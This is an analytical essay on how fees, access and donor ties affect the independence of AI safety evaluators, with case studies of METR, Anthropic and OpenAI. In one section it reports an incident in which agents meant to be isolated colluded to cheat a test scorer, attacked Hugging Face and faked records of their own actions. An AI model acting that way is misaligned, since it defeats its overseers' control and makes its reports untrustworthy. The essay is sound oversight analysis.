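# Fees and Independence in Third-Party AI Safety Certification

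## What AI certification sells and who can pay for it

AI safety certification is a service in which an outside organisation examines an AI system, or the company that develops it, and states publicly that it meets a written standard. It is part of a wider trade in testing and auditing AI. An organisation that does any of this work is an evaluator, and the company it examines is the evaluated firm. The evaluated firm often chooses and pays its own evaluator. Whether this compromises the evaluator's judgement depends on how the two sides set the fee and on what the evaluator stands to lose by reporting an unfavourable finding.

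### Why anyone wants a certificate

Bellwick, a hypothetical developer, sells hospitals an AI model that answers staff questions about patient records. It tells buyers that the model almost never shows a record to someone with no right to see it. If the true rate is one leak in 20,000 conversations, a hospital that tries 200 questions before signing has about a 1% chance of seeing a leak, so the trial will very probably reassure it. If its staff then hold a million conversations a year, the hospital should expect about 50 leaks.

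Bellwick can run far more tests than the hospital can, and it knows things that no amount of outside testing would uncover. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes certification as a remedy for this information imbalance. In its terms, the leak rate is a "credence attribute", which outsiders can establish only at great cost or after many observations. Whether Bellwick tested the model properly before release is a "Potemkin attribute", which outsiders cannot establish without inside information.

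Bellwick could help buyers by publishing more, but it has good reason to keep some of what they would want to know confidential, such as how the safeguards work or how an attacker might get round them, and most hospitals could not interpret that information anyway. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for the most capable general-purpose systems. It adds that if buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, the careless have a competitive advantage, because they can make the same claims at lower cost. In *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report series from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, developers give their own reasons for using outside assessors, who can confirm a safety claim, bring an independent method to it, and supply expertise.

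So Bellwick is paying for hospitals' belief that the certificate is accurate. That belief is worth money to Bellwick because it changes how hospitals behave when they see the certificate, even if the certificate is inaccurate.

### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

People use these words loosely, and a developer can gain from the looseness. Say that Bellwick hires an invented evaluator, Harrow.

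Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. Harrow sends the model 40,000 hostile questions and reports how many extracted a record, but gives no verdict.

An audit compares evidence with requirements set in advance. Bellwick has a written rule that no new version goes to hospitals before it passes a leak test. Harrow reviews the records of the last twelve releases, interviews the staff, and finds that eleven of the releases followed the rule.

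Certification is the public statement that may follow. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for the field, defines it as an attestation by a third party that specified requirements have been met. Harrow issues a certificate, and Bellwick puts it on its sales page. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) describes familiar programmes for information security and food safety, and ISO/IEC 42001 extends the format to how companies manage AI. A certificate is not a legal guarantee, and it is worth no more than the standard behind it. That is a real limit for AI. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September 2026 that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit of a leading AI system involves.

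In accreditation, a higher body examines Harrow and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent enough to do leak testing, without examining Bellwick's model.

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. Independence means freedom from another organisation's "control or authority". Payment is not part of the definition, so Harrow can earn all its income from Bellwick and still count as a third party, provided Bellwick does not control it. A consultant working under Bellwick's direction would be doing first-party assessment, and one working under a hospital's direction would be doing second-party assessment.

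### Who can pay

The evaluated firm is the natural payer, since the certificate brings it sales and nobody else has to organise anything. It does not have to pay in cash. AVERI, the auditing institute where Miles Brundage works, refuses money from the leading AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits (prepaid use of a company's models) from six technology companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Credits are much less tempting than a fee because they can't be used to pay salaries, but an evaluator that cannot test without them still depends on the companies that supply them.

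Customers could pay instead. Hospitals suffer if the judgement is wrong, so they want an accurate one. But if one hospital commissions a report and shares it, the others get it free, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first. If they all keep their reports private, Harrow has to repeat the same tests for each hospital.

Donors have no sale that depends on the evaluation's result. Elizabeth Barnes, founder of the non-profit evaluator METR, has written that it has not accepted payment from leading developers for running evaluations and relies on other funding. However, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic money as unpredictable and too small to support a large field.

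The remedy proposed there is a common fund that developers pay into for assessments. Bellwick's money would still go to evaluators, but Bellwick could not cut off Harrow's income by refusing to pay. The evaluators' independence would still depend partly on who runs the fund. An industry body answers to the same companies that the evaluators assess, which is presumably why Brundage and colleagues also list levies run by an independent administrator and pools run by a regulator.

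Brundage and colleagues seem to find insurers and regulators the most promising candidates. An insurer that covers Bellwick against claims from patients loses money if it underestimates the leak rate, and loses business if it overestimates it. But it has no such incentive to assess harm that nobody can sue over or that exceeds the insured limit, because that harm costs it nothing extra.

Government can pay from taxes and test systems with its own staff. That removes the commercial tie but may introduce a political one, and it depends on the state being able to hire people whom AI companies also want. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping of the field, found that funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, including in some cases the developers whose systems the evaluators help to assess.

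### Choosing, paying and receiving the report

People arguing about "who pays" often conflate three decisions: who selects the evaluator, who funds the work, and who can read the result.

Who selects the evaluator probably matters more for its independence than who pays. If a hospital association assigns Harrow to evaluate Bellwick, and Bellwick must pay $240,000 whatever Harrow concludes, Harrow cannot win next year's assignment by pleasing Bellwick. According to MINT Research, Brundage has floated a rule of this kind, under which "auditees can pay but not select". If instead a donor pays for everything but Bellwick decides which evaluators may see its unreleased models, Harrow still has a motive to stay on good terms with Bellwick. Brundage and colleagues likewise say that fees independent of results are necessary, but that an evaluator paid this way may still believe that future work or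 continued access depends on favourable findings.

A developer that controls which report is published can shop for a pass, even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose Bellwick's model fails the standard, and each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing this. If Bellwick commissions one report and has to publish it, the chance of an undeserved pass is 20%. If it can commission three, with independent errors, and publish the one it likes best, the chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

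A report cannot always be published in full, since it may describe weaknesses that attackers could use. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. Someone must then decide what to redact. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with a right to publish. Anthropic could redact sensitive material but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

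### What the fee is for

Harrow might charge by the hour, billing 600 hours at $400 for a total of $240,000. Accountants have a developed version of this method. ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), the rulebook of an international accountancy body, lists factors that can be considered in setting an audit fee, including the scale and complexity of the client's operations, the time the work needs, and the state of the client's records. Hourly billing rewards Harrow for working longer, even if the extra work finds nothing. If Harrow instead quotes the $240,000 in advance as a fixed price, it makes more profit by working fewer hours.

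A fee that rises with the client's size is easier to administer and roughly reflects the amount of work, but it is only loosely related to the risk. A large company with one low-risk product pays more than a small company with a high-risk model, so evaluators will prefer the large company.

Harrow could also base its fee on what the certificate is worth to Bellwick. If the certificate would bring Bellwick $5 million of extra profit, Bellwick should be willing to pay much more than $240,000. This pricing rewards evaluators for issuing certificates that buyers care about, which might be strict ones or only those that a law or a large customer demands. But because a refused certificate brings Bellwick no sales, a fee based on value can easily become a fee that depends on passing.

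Harrow can also charge for its reputation, because hospitals that have heard of it will trust its certificate more than an unknown rival's. This gives Harrow a reason to protect its reputation, which requires accurate certificates if outsiders eventually discover the wrong ones. If they rarely do, avoiding public embarrassment may be enough, and advertising may raise Harrow's income more than better testing would.

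Finally, the fee can depend on the result. Harrow might charge $100,000 for the work and another $200,000 if Bellwick passes, which gives Harrow a financial reason to pass Bellwick. The ACCA code bans contingent fees for audits. A fee for each flaw found is also contingent, but it rewards Harrow for finding flaws or exaggerating trivial ones.

### Reputation or quality

Suppose Harrow charges $360,000 and a less famous rival charges $240,000 for the same 600 hours on the same system. The extra $120,000 could pay for better work or for Harrow's name. To tell which, someone has to check both evaluators' findings independently. If 20 known flaws were present and each evaluator missed two, Harrow's extra fee is a reputation premium. If Harrow missed one and the rival missed six, some of the extra fee may pay for greater accuracy, though we can't tell how much from a single pair of evaluators.

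With data on many evaluators, one could estimate an equation such as:

log(fee) = a + b × reputation + c × measured quality + d × size and difficulty of the job + error

Fees track reputation if b is positive, meaning that a more trusted evaluator earns more for the same accuracy on a comparable job. They track measured quality if c is positive, meaning that a more accurate evaluator earns more at the same level of reputation. Both can be positive, but c could also be negative, as one would expect if evaluated firms pay extra for leniency. The term for size and difficulty is needed because famous evaluators may get harder jobs.

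A positive b can be legitimate. Harrow may have earned its reputation through years of accurate work, and the prospect of losing the premium may keep it honest. The premium is worrying if it persists after Harrow's accuracy falls.

The test needs disclosed fees and a measure of accuracy, and the second is harder to get. The measure has to separate false positives (certificates for systems that fail the standard) from false negatives (refusals for systems that meet it), the distinction Cihon and colleagues use to define an accurate certificate. A simple percentage of correct verdicts would be misleading, because if nine developers in ten meet the standard, an evaluator that passes everybody without looking is right 90% of the time. Somebody also has to establish the right answer, for instance through back-checks, in which a second party repeats part of the evaluator's work.

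### Independence in fact and in appearance

The ACCA code distinguishes two kinds of independence. Independence in fact, which the code calls "independence of mind", is the ability to reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise judgement. Independence in appearance is the absence of circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to think someone's judgement had been compromised.

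Independence in fact and independence in appearance do not always occur together. Harrow's lead tester might own Bellwick shares and still write a scrupulous report, which would be independent in fact but not in appearance. Another tester with no shares might appear independent but soften a finding out of friendship. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that this could happen to evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff, because they get a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and find it difficult to criticise people who have become almost friends.

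Outsiders cannot inspect a state of mind, so independence rules mostly govern what is visible, such as shareholdings, consulting work and the share of income from one client. Under the ACCA code, a fee that the client negotiates and pays always creates a "self-interest threat", although the code accepts the practice as normal. The safeguards become stricter as a firm depends more on one client. When a client of major public interest, such as a listed company or a bank, supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the work before it gives its opinion. If this continues for five years, the firm must normally resign.

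A limit like that fits AI badly because there are few frontier developers. An evaluator with seven clients of equal size gets about 14% of its revenue from each, but one with six gets about 17% from each and exceeds the limit with all of them. Brundage and colleagues concede that evaluators of frontier systems may need a higher threshold, or income from other work.

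## METR: an evaluator that declines fees from AI developers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It charges developers nothing, so it does not depend on any client's fees. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which makes it a good case for studying what dependence on developers remains when an evaluator takes no fees from them.

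### Where the money comes from

METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks.

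METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It was once open to gifts from individual lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding, according to an undated post by Barnes. An employee with shares in a developer has much the same interest in a favourable report as the developer, so the stricter rule removes a conflict of interest that the earlier one allowed.

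METR does accept "significant free tokens" from developers, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering (tokens are the word fragments in which developers measure model use). According to Barnes, several labs have given METR continuing free access for research even when it was not evaluating them. Tokens spent testing the company that supplied them do little for METR beyond making the test possible, but tokens for its general research are a subsidy, because METR would otherwise have to buy them with donations or do less research. METR's funding page does not give a yearly value for the free tokens.

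METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a test from the policy. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and what the person concerned contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read all of it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is close to the accountants' idea of independence in appearance. Writing the details down makes a conflict harder to dismiss, but METR's staff still have to imagine what the outsider would think.

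Donor funding removes the most direct pressure that an evaluated firm can apply. OpenAI cannot threaten METR's payroll by withholding next year's fee, and METR has no reason to be lenient to win a contract from a rival. METR's *Why donate?* attributes its independence to a wide range of donors. That range does help, since no small donor can do much damage by leaving. But an accountant would want to know how much of their income came from a single client, and METR's funding page names donors without giving amounts, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether one donor supplies 5% of the budget or 40%.

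### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, which they used mostly to work out how to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

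OpenAI let outsiders conduct the investigation described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, working under contract to METR, wrote the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free API credits and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Most of the transcripts were many millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 225 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 36 years to read them. So the team used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and checked what they could by hand.

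A donor could have covered the $400,000, but money could not have bought some of what OpenAI supplied. OpenAI raised METR's rate limit for the model from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million and switched off the filters that block hacking-related requests, which METR called crucial. It also chose which records to hand over.

This discretion greatly affected how much time and data the investigators had. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. After METR questioned in its first report how OpenAI had put the data together, OpenAI invited the team back for two more days. METR then noted in its second report that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back again with a much larger set. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, little more than a fifth of the final number. METR thanked OpenAI for its generosity but could not have required the extra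 access.

OpenAI also had a large say in the investigation's scope. It set the dates to be covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The dates excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A customer or regulator might well have started with these omitted topics.

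OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased others. METR said at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

What remained was unflattering. METR reported that over 90% of the agents active on the main message board when the attack began quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least 96 transcripts showed agents faking part of the record of their own actions. METR could still have been lenient with OpenAI in other ways, but it did not hide the main facts.

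The choice of reading tool is a more serious weakness. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), which drew on reporting by *TIME*, objected that "the tool, the subject and the funder were the same company". "Funder" is too strong, because OpenAI paid for the computing and METR's donors paid for its staff, but the rest of the objection is right. METR estimated that about 5% of the attacking agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model it used as the reading tool. METR acknowledged that the model made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it read about, and might have lied without anyone noticing. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge described the field as "using unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time".

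A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out that the method would fail completely if the models really were scheming together. Using a different developer's model would have removed this particular conflict, but METR would still have needed OpenAI's permission to give it confidential transcripts.

### How access can work as a payment

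In a footnote to the same report, METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that it had been aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in after future incidents. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

Few evaluators admit this much, and the footnote is the best evidence available that declining fees does not free an evaluator from the client's influence. It contains two motives for milder wording. METR has an interest in keeping good relations with OpenAI, and it has a public-spirited concern that companies will stop letting investigators in if investigators embarrass every company that does. The second motive may be harder to resist because it doesn't feel like a conflict of interest.

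Harrow could also lose money if Bellwick cut off its access. Suppose that donors give Harrow $3 million a year, including $1 million from people who give because Harrow can look inside Bellwick. If a harsh report raises the chance that Bellwick shuts Harrow out from 5% to 25%, publishing it costs Harrow an expected $200,000 a year in donations. This is true even if Bellwick never makes a threat or mentions the subject, and Harrow's accounts will show no income from Bellwick.

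Access is also harder to replace than a fee. If a client stops paying, a donor can replace the money, but only Bellwick can grant access to its unreleased models. And Harrow's staff will want access for reasons other than income. It lets them do research nobody else can do, and if they believe their work prevents disasters, they will believe that losing access makes one more likely.

The strength of the pressure depends on how much Bellwick would hurt itself by ending Harrow's access. If the access is private and informal, Bellwick can let it lapse without explanation. If Bellwick has announced the arrangement publicly, ending it a month after a critical report would look very bad. An evaluator with access to several developers is also less dependent on any one of them.

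In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude should not count as audits. The work consisted of informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the labs, and it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced a far more public arrangement on 15 October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In line with Amodei's September proposal, Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent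 chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions.

Anthropic also said that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition if the tokens are not counted. It less clearly meets the operational one, because its team works in Anthropic's offices, uses Anthropic's equipment and can see only what Anthropic allows. Anthropic presumably means that METR could survive without it, which is true of the organisation but not of this particular work.

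Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

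That is a large improvement on the early pilots, because readers now know that something is missing and roughly what it is. But they still have to trust that the evidence supports the conclusion. The more a developer redacts, the more the assessment's value depends on the evaluator's reputation, and the more it matters whether the evaluator had any reason to be lenient.

METR's record with Anthropic gives some reassurance. Earlier in 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence in the report did not establish it. It criticised the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that,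 with only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It published this original review alongside an updated one that took account of Anthropic's expected corrections.

Anthropic then gave METR more access, so in this case public criticism did not lead to exclusion. This was a fairly mild test, though, because METR accepted the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic, and criticism of a company's reasoning harms it much less than a finding that it should not have released the model.

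SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check because it had too few staff, was not meaningfully independent, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke (Gyges, 2026). The piece appeared in September, before Anthropic published its terms. The lack of a veto answers part of the complaint, since it protects a report that METR has already written, but it does not guarantee that METR will be there to write the next one. In this respect embedded evaluators differ from bank supervisors, to whom Amodei had compared them, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

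### Donors, friends and former colleagues

Critics have also asked where the donations come from. Bak-Coleman traced connections among AI companies, philanthropies and the twelve evaluators in the AI Evaluator Forum. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund philanthropies, the philanthropies fund evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had names like "Cleaner Futures".

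One of his examples is Page Hedley, chief executive of the Forum member Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Another is Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board, was previously its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator.

A donor who owns a large stake in an AI company gains from a reassuring report. But many of these philanthropies belong to or grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and treats catastrophic AI risk as a priority. A donor who gives out of concern about that risk might be more comfortable with alarming findings. There's no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. A long list of donors also offers less protection if most of them share an outlook or take advice from the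 same people.

Bak-Coleman does not cite any finding that was changed by a donor, and he says his argument is about the structure, not anyone's intentions. He expects the reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees have sold their shares. If true, this would reduce those people's financial interest, but it would do less about the appearance of a conflict, which is what METR's own reasonable-person test covers. METR's main answer is that it takes no money from frontier labs. That is a good answer to the charge that the labs pay it, but it doesn't address donors who own parts of the labs.

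Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee left to work at METR. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to judge what models can do.

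METR has disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally have to step aside. In a field this small, a rule that strict might exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. METR could still keep the closest relatives and friends of a company's employees off an assessment of that company, which seems reasonable to ask.

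### The rules evaluators wrote for themselves

After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the Forum pointed him to their independence guidelines, AEF-1. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the standard dates from 4 December 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR contributed to AEF-1 and has used it in its own reports, so the evaluators helped write the rules by which readers are meant to judge them, as professions often do.

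In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found what he calls glaring loopholes in the 19-page document. AEF-1 combines a general duty to clearly disclose any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation (section 2.4) with a checklist of specific questions. Most of his objections are to the specific questions, so each objection also needs to be checked against the general duty.

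The checklist's employment question covers only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman is right that this wording leaves out a recent job, a finished consultancy or a pending offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman cites Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his earlier job.

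Bak-Coleman's other METR example is less damaging than it first appears, because METR itself disclosed the conflict. One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. His source is the disclosures section of METR's own report, where METR mentioned the talks even though the checklist question did not require it to. But the evaluator still worked on the assessment. Someone hoping for an offer from Anthropic has a personal reason to please it, whoever pays METR, and readers can do little about that except trust the report less.

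Section 2.2 requires that the "system provider", meaning the developer under evaluation, did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman objects that a competitor could have such control. The requirement does not forbid this, though section 2.4(3) would require disclosure of a competitor's equity stake. His example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control. A rival's influence would tend to make an evaluator harsher on OpenAI, so the risk is more that OpenAI would be judged unfairly than that it would pass when it should fail.

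Bak-Coleman notes that the standard's treatment of family and friends deals with direct equity held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. He imagines an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister before assessing the company she still runs. No specific question on the checklist would cover this. The general duty should cover it, because no sensible reader would think the sister irrelevant. But a general duty works only if the evaluator applies it honestly, and a checklist exists partly because some evaluators might not do so.

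The objection about future access applies most directly to METR. Section 2.2 covers organisational and financial control, but not an evaluator's hope of being invited next year. An evaluator could disclose that hope under section 2.4, and METR's footnote about OpenAI did something similar. Disclosure would not remove the incentive, however, because the evaluator cannot grant itself access. Removing it would take a contract that the developer cannot easily end, or a law.

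Bak-Coleman's last complaint is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The rules he quotes cover a developer's control of the evaluator and a competitor's stake in the evaluator, but not a donor's stake in the developer, to which only the general duty seems to apply. METR names many of its donors, so a determined reader could look into their investments, but its funding page does not list those investments. A simple fix would be to ask every large donor to declare holdings in frontier developers.

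The Forum's members had already gone further than AEF-1 in one respect. In September, more than 100 people, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluators, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that developers not own, govern or have other significant commercial business with their embedded evaluators, and that evaluators accept no payment "or other reward" that depends on their findings. They also asked developers to bring in several organisations, give them access like that of the developers' own highly privileged staff, and protect them from retaliation, with funding that continues after an unflattering report.

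METR does well on the letter's financial conditions, because its donors can keep funding it whatever it finds about Anthropic. The ban on "other reward" is harder to apply. If renewed access is a reward for a lenient report, the letter prohibits it, but no developer would put such a bargain in writing, and the two sides may not even think of it as a bargain. The signatories would also allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic had a broader right in the autumn assessment, where it could redact any non-public information, although its stated reason, keeping useful secrets from competitors, probably counts as protecting intellectual property.

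The AI Evaluator Forum presents AEF-1 as one example and concedes that far more work is needed. That is a fair reply to the criticism that the standard is incomplete, but a weaker one to the point about recent employment. Other fields settled that issue long ago, and the Forum could fix it by adding one sentence.

### Enough people to do the work

Donations also have to pay for staff whom AI companies would like to hire. In the post already mentioned, Barnes described recruiting as METR's central constraint and said fundraising was part of the reason, because pay at AI developers had risen so fast. METR now advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, but developers can also offer shares, which METR does not have because it is a non-profit.

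METR has a small staff for the task. Its website lists 25 technical staff, and six METR employees are at Anthropic. Placing six people at each of the five developers with which METR has piloted assessments would take 30 people, leaving nobody for research or for the next incident. At OpenAI, a shortage of human readers pushed three investigators into relying on a model that had taken part in the attack.

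More money, from donors or a common fund, would let METR hire more readers and buy its own tokens instead of accepting free ones, but a developer that preferred another evaluator could still refuse METR access.

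## OpenAI's outside assessors: paid work for a handful of clients

METR can turn down developers' money because donors pay its staff. OpenAI offers to pay every outside organisation that assesses its models, and any of them can decline. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes two forms of compensation, which an assessor can combine: direct payment for the work, and help with the cost of using the models, through API credits or otherwise. OpenAI said it offers payment because the field needs stable funding, and it promised that no payment ever depends on the results.

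That promise rules out a bonus for a pass, but it doesn't cover whether OpenAI hires the assessor again. OpenAI also praised "sustained relationships" with assessors. Anthropic's stance against financial dependence is stricter on this point.

OpenAI did not say how much it pays its assessors, and they may not be free to say either. It published illustrative excerpts from its contracts, which define confidential information to include the terms of the agreement itself. An assessor bound by that clause can't disclose its fee without OpenAI's permission. Outsiders will therefore find it very hard to tell whether the better-paid assessors are more accurate or just better known.

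The same excerpts required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI said it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause it published does not limit refusals to those grounds. Results from unreleased models also count as confidential, so if OpenAI shelved a model after an alarming test, the assessor would need permission to tell the public why. Another excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the finding would be mostly of historical interest.

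In practice, OpenAI has allowed assessors to publish a fair amount. METR and the security firm Irregular published reports on GPT-5 after OpenAI reviewed them, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, published one on the earlier model o1. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI blocked other reports or whether assessors toned others down in advance.

### The November agreements

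In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the agreements, the assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

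Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has been the clearest about its financial terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and temporary desks. Transluce also makes Docent, a tool developers might use to analyse what AI agents do.

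Transluce's task is to review the tests OpenAI runs on its own models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task). OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce has editorial control of the report and will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

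It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This is a serious gap, because a developer may use its newest model internally for months before anyone outside the company knows about it. The full findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority will read them.

Transluce and OpenAI also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't settled the details. OpenAI will therefore be deciding how much to show Transluce next time while Transluce is writing its first report, which puts Transluce under much the same pressure that METR admitted to.

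METR, which also takes no fee, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR chooses its own priorities within that run. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also mentions a preliminary agreement for METR to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents.

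The other two assessors are businesses. Apollo gave up non-profit status in January 2026 and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a non-profit. It set up a separate team to build products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. A developer could therefore be both the subject of an Apollo report and a potential customer for Apollo's software. The separation helps, but both teams' income goes to the same company.

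Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team is to investigate whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they do so during internal use, and whether someone reading a model's reasoning would notice. It is unclear whether Apollo is taking payment for the pilot. OpenAI's 2025 offer of payment to all assessors would cover it, if that offer still stands.

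Apollo has negotiated better publication terms than those in the 2025 excerpts. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence but cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that too. The confirmation rule is a sensible protection against publishing gossip, but it is awkward when the information is about OpenAI's own failings, because OpenAI then decides whether to confirm it.

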